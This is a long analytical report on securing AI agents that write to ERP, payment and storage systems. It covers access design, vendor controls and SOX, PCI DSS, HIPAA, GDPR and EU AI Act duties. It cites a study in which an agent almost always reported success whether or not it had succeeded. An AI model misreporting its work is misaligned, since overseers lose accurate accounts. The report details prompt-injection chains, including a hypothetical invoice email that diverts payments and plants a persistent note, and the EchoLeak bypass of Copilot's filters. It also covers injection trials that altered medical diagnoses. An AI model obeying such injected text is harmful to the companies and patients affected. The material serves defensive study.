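*FinRobot* (Yang, Lin et al., 2025) describes a system for banks in which one agent assesses a wire transfer, another executes it and a third answers questions about it. A single planning engine uses a language model to turn a request into a list of steps, then chooses an agent for each step and gives it context and instructions. If a step fails or produces invalid output, the engine tries a fallback or asks a person to review it.

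Text that misleads the planner can affect the instructions to both the assessor and the executor, so the two may be less independent than two separate people would be. Yang and colleagues report that the system cut processing time by up to 40% and the error rate by 94% in trials on wire transfers and expense claims. These results are about ordinary work, so they don't show whether the assessor would stop a transfer that an attacker had caused the planner to start.

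Agents that exchange messages directly have a similar weakness. The ERP company SAP connects its assistant, Joule, to outside agents through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for passing tasks between agents. Joule sends the other agent a request as text, the only message type it currently supports. Here too, a login identifies the sender but not the origin of the text. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025), an industry proposal for securing agents, warns that malicious instructions can spread from agent to agent in this way.

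Clark and Wilson's argument holds unless people conspire, which is difficult and risky for them. With agents, it can fail without a conspiracy. If the payment agent pays whatever the invoice agent reports as approved, the invoice agent effectively has permission to pay. Using the same model for both probably makes this worse, because text that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. The payment decision should instead depend on records that the invoice agent cannot write, such as the purchase order, the goods receipt and a supplier record that only staff can change.

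### The user's rights or a service account

An agent needs a login to write to an ERP system. Companies commonly let it either act as the user who made the request, with all of that user's rights, or use a service account, an identity that belongs to software and often has standing permissions.

When an agent acts as the user, any separation of duties the company already enforces among its staff still applies. If a clerk can record invoices but can't change bank details, an agent working for that clerk can't change them either. But the agent also gets rights that the task doesn't need. SAP warns in its guidance on third-party MCP servers that forwarding a user's login token gives the server, and any agent behind it, that user's full permissions. The ERP system also records the agent's actions as the user's, so an investigator can't easily tell which of them entered a bank account number.

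A service account gives the agent its own identity, and an administrator can leave out rights the agent doesn't need. But the account's rights stay the same whoever is asking. An agent that serves buyers, invoice clerks and the treasurer needs the rights of all three groups, so a clerk could ask it to do something the ERP system would not let the clerk do directly. This makes the agent a confused deputy of the kind Hardy described, even without prompt injection.

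SAP recommends exchanging the user's token for a delegated token, a credential that lets software act for a named user within stated limits. The new token names the agent, keeps the user's identity for access checks and audits, and permits only what the particular tool requires. An agent with a narrow token for changing bank details could still change them incorrectly.

### What three vendors let an agent write

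SAP (2026) explains in a compliance brief how it controls its Joule agents. Microsoft documents an MCP server for its Dynamics 365 finance and operations software, and Oracle's *Associated Risks, Controls, and Mitigation Strategies* covers the connector for its NetSuite ERP system. All three companies rely mainly on the roles that already govern human users. They differ more in what an agent can write and who has to confirm it.

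| | SAP Joule | Dynamics 365 ERP server | NetSuite AI connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can write | Transactions that SAP supports, such as purchase orders and supplier invoices | Nearly anything a user can do in the application, including deleting records | New records and updates, where the user's role permits |
| Whose rights apply | At most the user's, under the agent's own identity | The security role of the identity that logs in | The user's, but never an administrator's |
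| Confirmation before a write | The approval workflows that the company already has | No general confirmation step described | Left to the outside AI application |
| Outside agents | Only through routes that SAP endorses | Two Microsoft platforms by default; administrators can add others | Allowed once an administrator and the user both agree |

Microsoft's server has the widest scope. An earlier version had 13 tools for specific business functions, but Microsoft is retiring it in 2026 in favour of general tools that open forms, fill in fields and press buttons. The new tools make "millions of actions" available, so the agent's security role is now the main limit on what it can do. If a company gives the agent a broad role for convenience, there is no longer a short list of tools to restrict it.

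Microsoft excludes the forms for managing users, assigning roles and configuring separation of duties, so an agent can't use them to widen its own permissions. The server also doesn't support attachments, so an invoice in a PDF has to reach the model through another connection, which for the manufacturer would be the mailbox.

Microsoft also supplies sample instructions that developers can copy into an agent. They describe an "autonomous data entry agent" and tell it not to stop to ask the user for input, although another line allows questions when the task is unclear. Microsoft presents the text as a starting point, and it suits routine data entry. But an injected instruction can be clear, so the exception for unclear tasks would not protect against it. A company that wants a person to confirm a change of bank details has to add that step itself, preferably outside the model.

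What SAP's Joule can do depends on the product and on which features the company has switched on. SAP says it can create purchase orders and upload supplier invoices under the user's own authorisations. In the compliance brief, SAP promises that an agent acting for a user can't exceed that user's rights and must follow the same approval workflows as people. This design is sensible, but it doesn't add a second approval for new bank details if the company has never required one. Particular actions can have extra checks. For example, a speaker in SAPinsider's *Meet the Experts* describes a Joule agent that needs human approval before it emails a customer.

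SAP also says that users can reverse an agent's actions. That works for a draft order or a mistaken accounting entry, but it doesn't bring back money that the bank has already sent.

SAP publishes a template for a Joule agent that creates users, assigns roles and resets passwords when asked in ordinary language. Someone who misled such an agent might get it to give one user roles that the company had deliberately kept separate. The underlying permissions still apply, but they might not prevent this, because an agent built to assign roles must have permission to assign them.

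Oracle is the most open of the three about prompt injection. It warns that an attack could cause an agent to make payments or grant approvals the user did not intend, and says that the weakness in the model is outside NetSuite's control. NetSuite blocks administrator roles, prevents tools from exceeding the user's permissions, and logs every use. Oracle's *MCP Standard Tools SuiteApp* adds that users with the connector permission can create and update any record that the web interface and their role allow, and suggests a separate, narrower role for this work.

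NetSuite's tools can't send web requests to outside addresses, but the records they return go to an outside AI application, which may have other connections that this restriction doesn't cover. Oracle advises customers to prefer AI applications that ask for confirmation before sensitive actions, which leaves an important check to software that Oracle doesn't control.

### SAP's dispute over outside agents

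SAP (2026) has gone furthest in restricting other companies' agents. Its API policy covers the interfaces that programs use to read and write SAP data. The policy prohibits connecting these interfaces to AI systems that plan and carry out sequences of calls, except through architectures that SAP endorses.

Accounts differ on how much access SAP's policy gives outside agents. According to Techzine's *SAP blocks external AI agents, Salesforce and ServiceNow don't*, SAP's chief customer officer, Thomas Saueressig, said that agents could enter only by A2A through Joule. In a presentation on the policy, SAP (2026) says that customers may use any outside AI platform that connects through endorsed A2A or MCP routes, and that there are no automatic blocks. The written position is the better guide to what customers may do, but according to SAP's architecture pages, two-way communication with outside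 agents through its gateway isn't available yet.

A Salesforce demonstration showed how an agent might avoid the restriction. The agent entered suppliers into SAP on its own, according to *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026), an article in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor. Salesforce argued that this didn't break the policy because the agent had used service accounts and the ordinary user interface instead of the protected programming interfaces. Experts disagreed about whether it broke the policy.

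Critics call the policy protectionism, and SAP does sell the approved routes, but the demonstration also shows a security problem. The agent could create suppliers, which is one of the permissions auditors watch most closely, and it did so through service accounts, which don't inherit a particular user's limits. A rule about programming interfaces doesn't address that problem if the agent can type into the same forms as a person.

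### Wrong entries without an attacker

An agent can also damage the accounts by misunderstanding an ordinary request. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested this on Odoo 19, a widely used ERP system. The researchers built a fictional company with products, suppliers, prices and delivery times, and let an agent write and run its own code against the system. In one task, the agent had to supply 40 chairs to one customer within 7 days and 30 to another within 10, stay within both budgets and keep a gross margin of at least 25%. A separate program then compared the final database with the correct result.

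Ivanov and colleagues tested an agent on ten easy ERP tasks, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest supplier. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it scored above 80%. They then ran the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 20 scenarios of increasing difficulty. In the medium scenarios, it often found a workable plan that wasn't the cheapest. In the hardest, it stopped meeting the requirements and linked its records less reliably, which would make its work harder to audit. GPT-5 planned about as well as Claude or better, but made more faulty calls to the software.

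Some of the mistakes would look normal in the accounts:

- A policy allowed orders only from American suppliers. The agent's code ignored the country field and looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the supplier's name.
- The agent had to write off circuit boards with water damage. It assumed they were in a fridge, found no fridge in the records and concluded that someone had already thrown them away.
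- In complex purchasing tasks, the agent retrieved the margin and delivery rules correctly and then left them out of its plan.

Later steps wouldn't correct the supplier mistake. The three-way match would pass because the order, the goods receipt and the invoice would all agree, even though company policy ruled out the supplier. An error in a supplier's master record can affect more transactions. For example, a wrong payment term applies to every later invoice from that supplier.

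The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the feedback it received. Odoo returned an error when a field name was wrong, but accepted an order that broke company policy. The scores are probably out of date, since both models are from 2025 and the agent had little documentation. The lack of feedback about policy violations is a more lasting problem, because it comes from the ERP system and a better model won't change it.

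*Grounding LLM Agents in Business Processes* notes that SAP's machine-readable service descriptions list the available data but not the order in which a business uses it. This may be why business processes are hard to infer from an ERP system. An agent could know how to create a goods receipt without knowing that someone has to count the goods first. SAP warns that connecting agents directly to its raw interfaces carries a significant risk of incorrect transactions. SAP has an interest in saying so because it sells an alternative with more business context, but the Odoo results support the warning.

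Even a low error rate per step can affect many invoices. Suppose the manufacturer's agent handled each invoice in five steps, got each step right 99% of the time, and made its errors independently. It would process about 95% of invoices (0.99⁵) without a mistake, so out of 500 invoices a month, about 25 would contain at least one error. The match would catch some of these, but the agent's own reports would not reliably identify the rest.

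*Anchor* (2026) introduces a larger test, ERP-Bench, with 300 tasks in Odoo 19 that follow 29 workflow patterns. Each task starts from a fresh database. The tasks cover customer orders, inventory and manufacturing, while Ivanov and colleagues tested order fulfilment and staff administration. Neither study focuses on paying suppliers, so both are only indirect evidence about an agent like the manufacturer's.

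### What Sarbanes-Oxley requires

The law requires some companies to have controls over these entries. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act applies to companies that file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including many foreign companies with shares listed in the US. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify those reports and confirm that they have evaluated the company's controls. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor report on those controls.

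Under the SEC's definition, this control must give reasonable assurance that the company records transactions properly and spends money only as management and directors have authorised. It must also prevent or promptly detect any unauthorised use of assets that could materially affect the accounts. The Act doesn't mention AI agents or prescribe separation of duties, but companies rely on that separation to show that their controls work.

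A material weakness is a gap in controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company won't prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. Management can't describe its controls as effective if they have one. Conflicting permissions may count as a material weakness before anyone has misused them, because the definition covers misstatements that could happen. If the manufacturer were listed in the US, its auditor would notice that €24 million of supplier invoices a year passed through one identity. Whether this was a material weakness would depend on the company's size and its other controls, such as a monthly comparison with suppliers' statements.

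An auditor would probably ask:

- Which identity made each entry, and for which user?
- What can that identity do across all connected systems, including those outside the ERP system?
- Who can change the agent's instructions, tools or model, and who tests it afterwards?
- Who approved each payment, and what evidence did they see?
- How does the company find wrong entries that the agent reported as successful?

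Good logs are enough to answer the first of these. SAP says its audit trail records who acted, what they were allowed to do, what they did and on whose behalf, including actions the system blocked. But an auditor investigating a diverted payment would also want to know which text led the agent to make it, and SAP doesn't list that.

Changes are harder for auditors to assess in an agent than in ordinary software. Auditors can often test an automated control once and rely on the result until someone changes the program, because the same input produces the same output. They test a person's work by taking samples. An agent is more like a person here, because the wording of an invoice can affect what it does and a vendor can replace the model behind it. Auditors would probably want samples of its work from throughout the year, unless ordinary code made the final check.

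The manufacturer could remove two of its agent's three conflicts by taking away the permission to change supplier records. The agent has to read a supplier's bank details to pay an invoice, but it doesn't have to change them. It could still both record and pay invoices, so the manufacturer would need to compare each payment with an approved order or have someone else release it.

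## How is regulated data exposed when an agent can read it?

An agent can expose the personal details of staff and customers in the manufacturer's 40,000 cloud storage files just by reading them. To use a file, the agent's software copies the text into the model's input, and the text can then reach places where the storage service's permissions no longer apply. Taking away write permissions would protect the manufacturer's supplier records but do little to protect these files.

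### Five ways out of a data store

Ordinary programs leak data too, but a programmer has decided which fields they read and where they send them. For an agent, much of what it reads and where it sends it depends on what the model has already read during the task.

The model often runs on another company's servers, sometimes in another country, and everything in its input goes there. Many agents also rely on a search index. To build one, software splits documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and usually stores the text beside the numbers. When someone asks a question, the software converts it the same way and adds the passages with the closest numbers to the model's input, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The index is a second copy of the documents. Unless engineers copy the permissions too and keep them up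 to date, an employee who has lost access to a file may still get answers from it.

Logs and memory hold further copies of the data. Engineers log the model's inputs and outputs to find faults, so a log can contain whole passages from personnel files that most of its readers do not have permission to open. An agent's memory can bring details from one person's task into someone else's.

An agent can leak regulated data most directly through its tools, because outsiders can read some of what the model puts in a tool call, such as the text of an email. It can also leak data through a link to an image. If the image's web address contains a customer's details, the reader's software sends those details to the attacker's server when it fetches the image. The manufacturer's agent could even leak data through the reference line of a payment, since 140 characters are enough for a name, an address and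 an account number.

| Way out | What the manufacturer could lose | Who could then read it |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The text of every file the agent opens | The provider, or anyone who breaks into its systems |
| Search index | Passages copied from the files | Any employee whose questions the index answers |
| Logs | Prompts, tool arguments and results | Engineers, auditors and monitoring firms |
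| Memory | Notes from earlier tasks | Users of later tasks |
| Tools | Anything the model puts in an email, shared file or payment reference | The recipient |

### What a permission check leaves out

The storage service checks whether the agent may read a payroll file, and the mail service checks whether it may send email. Both checks can work correctly while the agent emails the payroll file to a stranger, because the mail service has no information about where the text came from. Narrower storage permissions and short-lived credentials reduce what the agent can read, but they don't control where the data goes after a permitted read. Researchers have found leaks of this kind in agents from Microsoft and Salesforce.

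Data can lose its protection before any tool sends it. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) describes a medical reporting application whose database had strict access rules. The application copied patient records into temporary objects on the user's side and built the model's prompts from those copies. The database's rules didn't cover the copies, so any logged-in user with an intercepting proxy, a common tool for viewing and changing web traffic, could read them or alter them on their way to the model. The application also opened one conversation with the model at start-up and reused it for every request, so an injection in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report.

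In other cases, the data store checks the agent's permissions instead of the user's. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) reports a December 2025 test of a travel-booking agent that the security firm had built with invented customers and card numbers. Tenable gave the agent restrictive instructions and a tool that fetched one reservation at a time. When a tester asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran the tool three times and returned all three customers' card details. The tester also used the agent's permission to edit reservations to change a price from $1,000 to $0.

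This was a confused deputy, the same flaw as the credential lookup in AP2's sample code. The agent was allowed to read every reservation, and nothing checked whether the customer was entitled to see any of them. It was not indirect prompt injection, because the tester typed the requests directly. Code that took the customer's identity from the login and returned only that customer's bookings would have prevented the disclosure, whatever the tester typed. Tenable sells security products for AI, and one demonstration on its own agent doesn't show how common the mistake is. But Copilot Studio lets employees build agents without programming, and many of them have probably never had to consider whose permissions a tool uses.

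### Identity checks without identities

A company can block some of these routes by keeping personal data away from the model. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe a system they helped deploy that does this for a US consumer credit product. Its agents carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which financial firms use to establish who an applicant is. Previously, staff and rule-based software handled about 100 cases a day, and the median case took two to three days.

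In the new system, one agent coordinates four others. They verify identity documents, fetch credit bureau data, work out whether the policy on bank transfers applies, and determine whether the applicant needs extra verification. The coordinating agent then recommends accepting or rejecting the applicant, or referring the case to a person.

The applicant's documents never reach the model. An extraction stage passes on only the fields the check needs. A program called a redaction proxy then removes personal details or replaces them with codes before the data reaches the model. A passport scan might become a document type, a validity flag and "applicant 7F3Q". The table that links 7F3Q to a name stays in the lender's environment.

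This protects the lender by keeping names and document text from the model provider and by limiting any instructions hidden in a document to the extracted fields. A malicious value in one of those fields can still reach the model. Guda and colleagues propose comparing the recorded reasons for each decision with the reasons the lender's policy would produce. This would reveal an injection that caused a decision to depart from the policy, but it would miss a false value that led to a decision the policy allowed. Redaction also removes context, so the system has to refer a case to a person when the extracted fields don't contain the answer.

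The system's enforcement point, the ordinary code that allows or refuses each tool call, is at the MCP layer. Guda and colleagues publish a reference design for it with three checks before any tool runs:

1. May this agent use this tool for this kind of case?
2. May the data cross the boundary to that tool?
3. Is the policy behind this step approved and current?

The code logs a tool call before and after it runs, and sends the case to a person if a check fails. The logging and checks cover only calls that pass through the MCP layer. If a script contacts a tool directly, the call is not logged, and the system may certify a case that broke the rules. Guda and colleagues consider this the main way the design fails in practice.

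Every tool call also has to include the case number. The first version logged calls without recording which application they belonged to. This was a legal problem because a US lender that refuses credit must give the main reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered. The engineers made the case number a mandatory header, so internal auditors could start from any refusal and find each document check and policy lookup behind it. Auditors still can't tell from the case number which piece of the model's input changed an outcome.

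Access reviews also found that the agents ran on service accounts with far more permissions than any single case needed, and nobody could justify the excess. The lender's identity system was designed for human employees with defined jobs and could not limit a login to one agent's task. No agent had misused a tool, but the reviewers still treated the extra permissions as a control failure because a regulated firm has to show that an agent could not have exceeded its task.

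### Results in daily use

The system settled about four in five cases on the same day, and human reviewers finished the rest within a week. The median time so fell from 2–3 days to less than one, but the average may have fallen less. If every quick case took a full day and every referred case a full week, the average would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.2 days, though the true figure is probably lower.

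Guda and colleagues don't report how many decisions were correct or how the system performed under attack, and the lender's records are confidential. Their evidence is mainly what auditors found and what came up in daily use, including three problems they report as negative results.

The most serious failure involved an outdated policy. The compliance team had dropped the extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy reached the system, but the agents could not use it until a person approved it, so they kept applying the old rule and put customers through unnecessary checks. Internal auditors noticed the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. The paper inconsistently describes the approval step as both the cause of the failure and the remedy. Guda and colleagues suggest treating a delivered but unapproved policy as a warning and sending the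 affected cases to a person.

Adding the case number also took a lot of work. The existing MCP tools had no field for it, so the engineers had to change each tool's interface and retest the tool. Guda and colleagues conclude that a company should work out what auditors will need before it builds the tools.

The last problem was the lender's two-factor authentication, not the model. It required both a working mobile number and a working email address, and roughly one applicant in nine had only one of them. These applicants couldn't enter the automated process, however good their credit. The lender considered a separate route for them but dropped it as too expensive. The four-in-five figure counts only applicants who entered the process, so about 71% of all applicants (8/9 × 4/5) got a same-day result.

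### Changing a diagnosis without stealing a record

Redaction suits an identity check because the decision depends on a few fields. A medical report depends on what doctors have written, so the model has to read free text. Kearns tested a safer design for this situation, using the medical application described above.

In the original design, one agent had every tool. The safer design divided the work among four agents, gave each only the data and tools for its part, and built the prompts on the server. It also allowed only listed tool calls and scanned each request for text that resembled known injections. Kearns ran both designs in May and June 2026 with five small, inexpensive models and synthetic patient records. Each model produced 40 ordinary hospital reports and 40 Covid-19 reports under each design, or 800 in total.

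The 500 attacks came from 20 scenarios for each of three routes. An attacker could alter a user's request in transit, write in a free-text field of the hospital record, or plant text in the X-ray records that the search index returns. Altered requests succeeded 59% of the time against the original design. Kearns didn't test them against the safer design, where the user's software no longer supplies any part of the prompt. The success rate in the safer design fell from 42% to 25% for attacks through free-text fields, and from 31% to 10% for attacks through retrieved records.

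Sorting the last two routes by what the attacker wanted gives a less even picture:

| Attacker's goal | Trials per design | Success, original design | Success, safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis through a free-text field | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved record | 50 | 48% | 20% |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Make an agent use a tool | 25 | 28% | 0% |
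| Replace the report's content | 25 | 40% | 0% |

Patient records leaked in seven trials under the original design and in none under the safer design. The safer design still had three disclosures, but they revealed only system details such as the agent's instructions. Much of the protection against tool misuse came from outside the model. In six of the seven trials where the safer design stopped an unwanted tool call, the model still attempted the call and the list blocked it.

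Attacks that changed a diagnosis through a free-text field succeeded in 23 of 30 trials before the redesign and 22 afterwards. Two of these attacks were written as physician's notes with an instruction to report a particular probability of Covid-19, and they succeeded against every model under both designs. The agent that writes the report is supposed to use physicians' notes, and the attacker needed no extra data or tools. False stock claims misled AP2's shopping agents for much the same reason. The consequences could be worse here, because an altered report looks normal and a doctor may act on it.

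The X-ray classifier is a separate program that doesn't generate text. Kearns proposes that ordinary code should write its result directly into the report after the model has finished, so that injected text could no longer change the result. Nobody has tested this yet, and it would not protect conclusions that the model has to draw from the notes.

The safer design also raised the accuracy of reports from 72.5% to 86.5%, perhaps because each agent had a smaller task. Reports took longer to produce, and the cost rose by no more than 20% for four of the five models.

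Kearns wrote and scored the attacks alone, ran each scenario once per model and design, and grouped the attacks by goal after seeing the results. Zero successes in 25 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13%. The original design was unusually weak, so a company that already builds its prompts on a server would probably gain less. The failure to protect the diagnosis is more convincing than the exact size of the improvements because it occurred with every model tested, though larger models might do better.

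### Card data: PCI DSS

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) binds companies that store, process or transmit card data, mainly through their contracts with banks and card networks. The PCI Security Standards Council published the current version, 4.0.1, on 11 June 2024 without adding or removing any requirements, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*. The last of version 4.0's postponed requirements became mandatory on 31 March 2025, according to Keyfactor's *PCI DSS*.

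PCI DSS applies in full to AI systems. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, published in September 2025, explains how to apply it (Jamieson, 2025). Requirements 3 and 4 protect card data in storage and in transit, respectively. Requirement 7 limits access to what a job needs, and Requirement 10 covers logging. The council recommends giving an agent its own limited credentials and, where possible, replacing full card numbers with payment tokens or with single-use or shortened numbers. An AI travel agent like Tenable's could identify a booking without a card number.

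Under PCI DSS Requirement 7.2.5, companies must assign and regularly review the privileges of service accounts like those in the credit system. Delinea's *PCI DSS 4.0.1 and identity security compliance* applies the same requirement to AI agents.

The council also recommends logging enough to audit an agent's prompts and, where possible, its reasoning. If a prompt contains a card number, the log becomes another store of card data that Requirement 3 covers. Removing the number before it enters the prompt is safer than cleaning the log afterwards.

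### Health data: HIPAA

Under the minimum-necessary standard in HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, healthcare providers, insurers and the contractors that handle health data for them must make reasonable efforts to limit that data to what the purpose requires. J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information* reproduces the rule, which exempts disclosures to, or requests by, a healthcare provider for treatment. The exemption doesn't mention a hospital's internal use of its own records, so it may not cover everything the hospital's agent reads.

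eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the text as of 16 July 2026, requires an organisation to identify which members of its workforce need which categories of data, and to limit their access accordingly. The organisation may not use an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so. Loading a patient's whole record into the model's input in case something proves useful would be hard to justify.

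A hospital could copy the credit system's method and replace identities with codes. HIPAA stops treating the data as identifiable if the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and account numbers, and doesn't know of another way to identify the patient from what remains. Alternatively, an expert can find that the risk of identification is very small. The codes must not be based on information about the patient, which rules out a scrambled social security number, and the hospital must not disclose how to reverse them.

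The US health department issued a final rule amending the Privacy Rule in November 2026, almost six years after proposing it. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) lists changes including faster access for patients, free transfers to personal health apps and more sharing with social services. The proposal also included a new exception to the minimum-necessary standard for coordinating a patient's care, so organisations should compare the July text with the final rule. Major federal rules normally take effect at least 60 days after publication, so the July text probably still applied in early December 2026.

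### Personal data: GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and covers personal data of every kind, including the manufacturer's staff and customer files. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose. Paying supplier invoices requires almost none of the 40,000 files, so the manufacturer would struggle to justify giving its agent access to all of them.

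Chapter V of the GDPR governs transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area. A company needs a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, or a safeguard such as the EU's standard contractual clauses, unless a narrow exception applies. Sending a file containing personal data to a model on servers outside the area is a transfer, even if the company only wants a summary.

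After redaction, the lender can still link each code to an applicant, so the data remains personal in the lender's hands. Whether it is personal for the model provider depends on whether the provider could realistically identify anyone. Guda and colleagues argue that what reaches the provider is no longer personal data, which is too strong as a general rule. The credit system operates in the US, so the question hasn't arisen there in practice.

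Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone when they have legal or similarly serious effects. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Redacting the model's input doesn't remove this restriction.

### Logs: the EU AI Act

The AI Act adds logging duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The same minimum applies to companies that use the systems (European Commission, *Article 26*), although financial institutions keep their logs under financial services law.

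These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. A system already in use before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Annex III includes evaluating a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. The manufacturer's invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that used the same storage to evaluate staff for promotion probably would be.

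Keeping detailed logs for six months can conflict with data minimisation, and both articles on keeping logs allow for exceptions under data protection law. The reference design by Guda and colleagues avoids part of the conflict by logging hashes of what each tool received and returned. An auditor who has the original data can check it against the hashes, so the log doesn't need a second copy. But someone could recover a short value, such as a nine-digit identity number, from a plain hash by guessing, as with the carts in AP2. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, as long as the company stores the key away from the log.

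## How does one malicious input spread from system to system?

The manufacturer's agent has a separate login for each of its four systems, and each system enforces its own limits. But the same model reads from and writes to all four, so an attacker who wants the money or the files doesn't have to break into each one. A sentence in an email can lead the model to change a supplier record, and the changed record can then determine where a payment goes.

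### Routes and reach

A route exists from system A to system B if the agent can read outsiders' text in A and write to B. Outsiders can put text into all four of the manufacturer's systems, and the agent can write to all four, so every system has a route to the other three. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 routes through one agent. For *n* systems like these, there are *n*(*n* − 1) routes, so a fifth system would raise the total to 20. The administrator who approves that fifth connection will probably think of it as one new route rather than eight.

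Reach is the set of systems, records and money that a single compromised input can affect. You can find it by following every route out of the system where the input arrives, then every route out of the systems those lead to, until no new systems turn up. With the manufacturer's single agent, this takes one step because every system has a direct route to every other.

Dividing work among several agents makes reach harder to see. If the manufacturer had one agent read the mailbox and write invoices to the ERP system, and another read the ERP system and order payments, the number of routes would fall from 12 to 2. But a malicious email could still reach the payment service through the records that the invoice agent writes.

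Sometimes the injected instruction is itself copied, for instance into a notes field, and another model acts on it later. The agent can also write a false value, such as a wrong account number, which can cause errors even in programs that don't use a language model. An ordinary payment run, for example, would send the money to whatever account the supplier master record contained. Any assessment of the agent's reach therefore has to include stored records and everything that reads them, perhaps weeks later. Chen and colleagues call the corruption of stored state "memory poisoning" and list it among nine recurring kinds of failure in agent systems. They found research on protecting an agent's memory weak compared with research on attacks.

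The route model counts a route to a folder of drafts the same as a route to the payment service, and it shows which attacks are possible but not how likely they are to succeed. If an attack needed four steps and each independently worked half the time, the whole chain would succeed in one attempt out of 16, or about 6%. But an attacker can easily send many emails, and after 11 such attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of at least one success (1 − (15/16)¹¹ ≈ 0.51). Real steps are unlikely to be independent, because a model that has followed the attacker's text once will probably follow it again in the same session.

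### From an invoice email to a stored note

The manufacturer and the following attack on it are hypothetical, and the example assumes that the model follows the attacker's instructions at every step. It begins with an email that looks like an invoice from a regular supplier.

| Effect | Checks that passed | Why they passed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the email | Mail filter | The message contains no malware, and the mailbox accepts invoices from anyone |
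| The supplier's bank account changes in the ERP system | ERP role; format test on the account number | The agent may edit supplier records, and the thief's account is a real one |
| The agent pays the supplier | Payment login; daily limit; comparison with the supplier record | The credential is genuine, the amount is below €500,000, and the record now contains the thief's account |
| Staff and customer files go to an outside address | Storage and mail permissions | The agent may read and share every file and may send mail |
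| A note with further instructions stays in storage | Storage permission | The agent may save files |

Checking the payment against the supplier record does not catch the fraud, because the agent has already edited the record and both now contain the thief's account number. Some banks also compare the payee's name with the name on the account, which might stop the payment. The example assumes that this check is missing or that the thief has opened an account in a similar name.

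The email might have been labeled as external, but the manufacturer's own agent wrote the note in the company's own storage, so nothing shows a later session that the note's contents came from an outsider. If staff discover the fraud a week later, delete the email and correct the bank account, the next session that reads the note could change the account again. To clean up properly, the manufacturer would have to review everything the agent wrote after it read the email, which is possible only if the logs tie each change to a session.

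In the worst case, the manufacturer loses €500,000, the equivalent of 125 average invoices, and all 40,000 files in one day. An agent that opened the files one at a time would have to open one every 2.2 seconds, but speed hardly matters if the storage service lets it share a whole folder with a single call.

No limit comparable to the €500,000 daily ceiling applies to the files. If the ceiling resets at midnight, an attack that started late in the evening could take €1 million by morning, and the note could restart the attack on later days.

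### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot found by itself

Researchers have demonstrated several of these steps separately, mostly in products from Microsoft and Salesforce. Salesforce mainly sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores a company's customer details and sales. Five of the demonstrations compare as follows.

| Case | Entry point | Authority used | Exit or effect | Repair |
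|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email to an employee | The employee's right to read mail, files and chats | An image address that the browser loads | Microsoft, May 2025 |
| Zenity's email, Copilot Studio | Email to a customer-service agent | The agent's access to CRM records | An email to the attacker | Microsoft, April 2025 |
| Zenity's planted records, Salesforce Einstein | Support cases created from outside | The agent's right to edit customer records | Changed customer email addresses | Salesforce, July 2025 |
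| ShareLeak, Copilot Studio | A form in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system | The agent's access to customer data | Data sent to the attacker | Microsoft, January 2026 |
| PipeLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | A public form for sales enquiries | The agent's access to sales leads | Data sent to the attacker | Salesforce, by April 2026 |

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of the security firm Aim Security, found EchoLeak, a zero-click vulnerability in Copilot. A zero-click attack needs nothing from the victim beyond normal use of the product. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

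The attacker's email to an employee has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot's search retrieves the email as relevant. To make that likely, the researchers sent one long email with many sections, each headed with a common office topic such as onboarding or leave. The email's text then led Copilot to take the most sensitive item from its input and put it in the web address of an image. The employee's browser sent that item out when it tried to load the image.

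Microsoft had placed checks along this path. A classifier for injected prompts missed the email because it addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed links written in an alternative format. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address it received, which made the service a classic confused deputy. Copilot read the data with the employee's own access rights, so no permission check failed.

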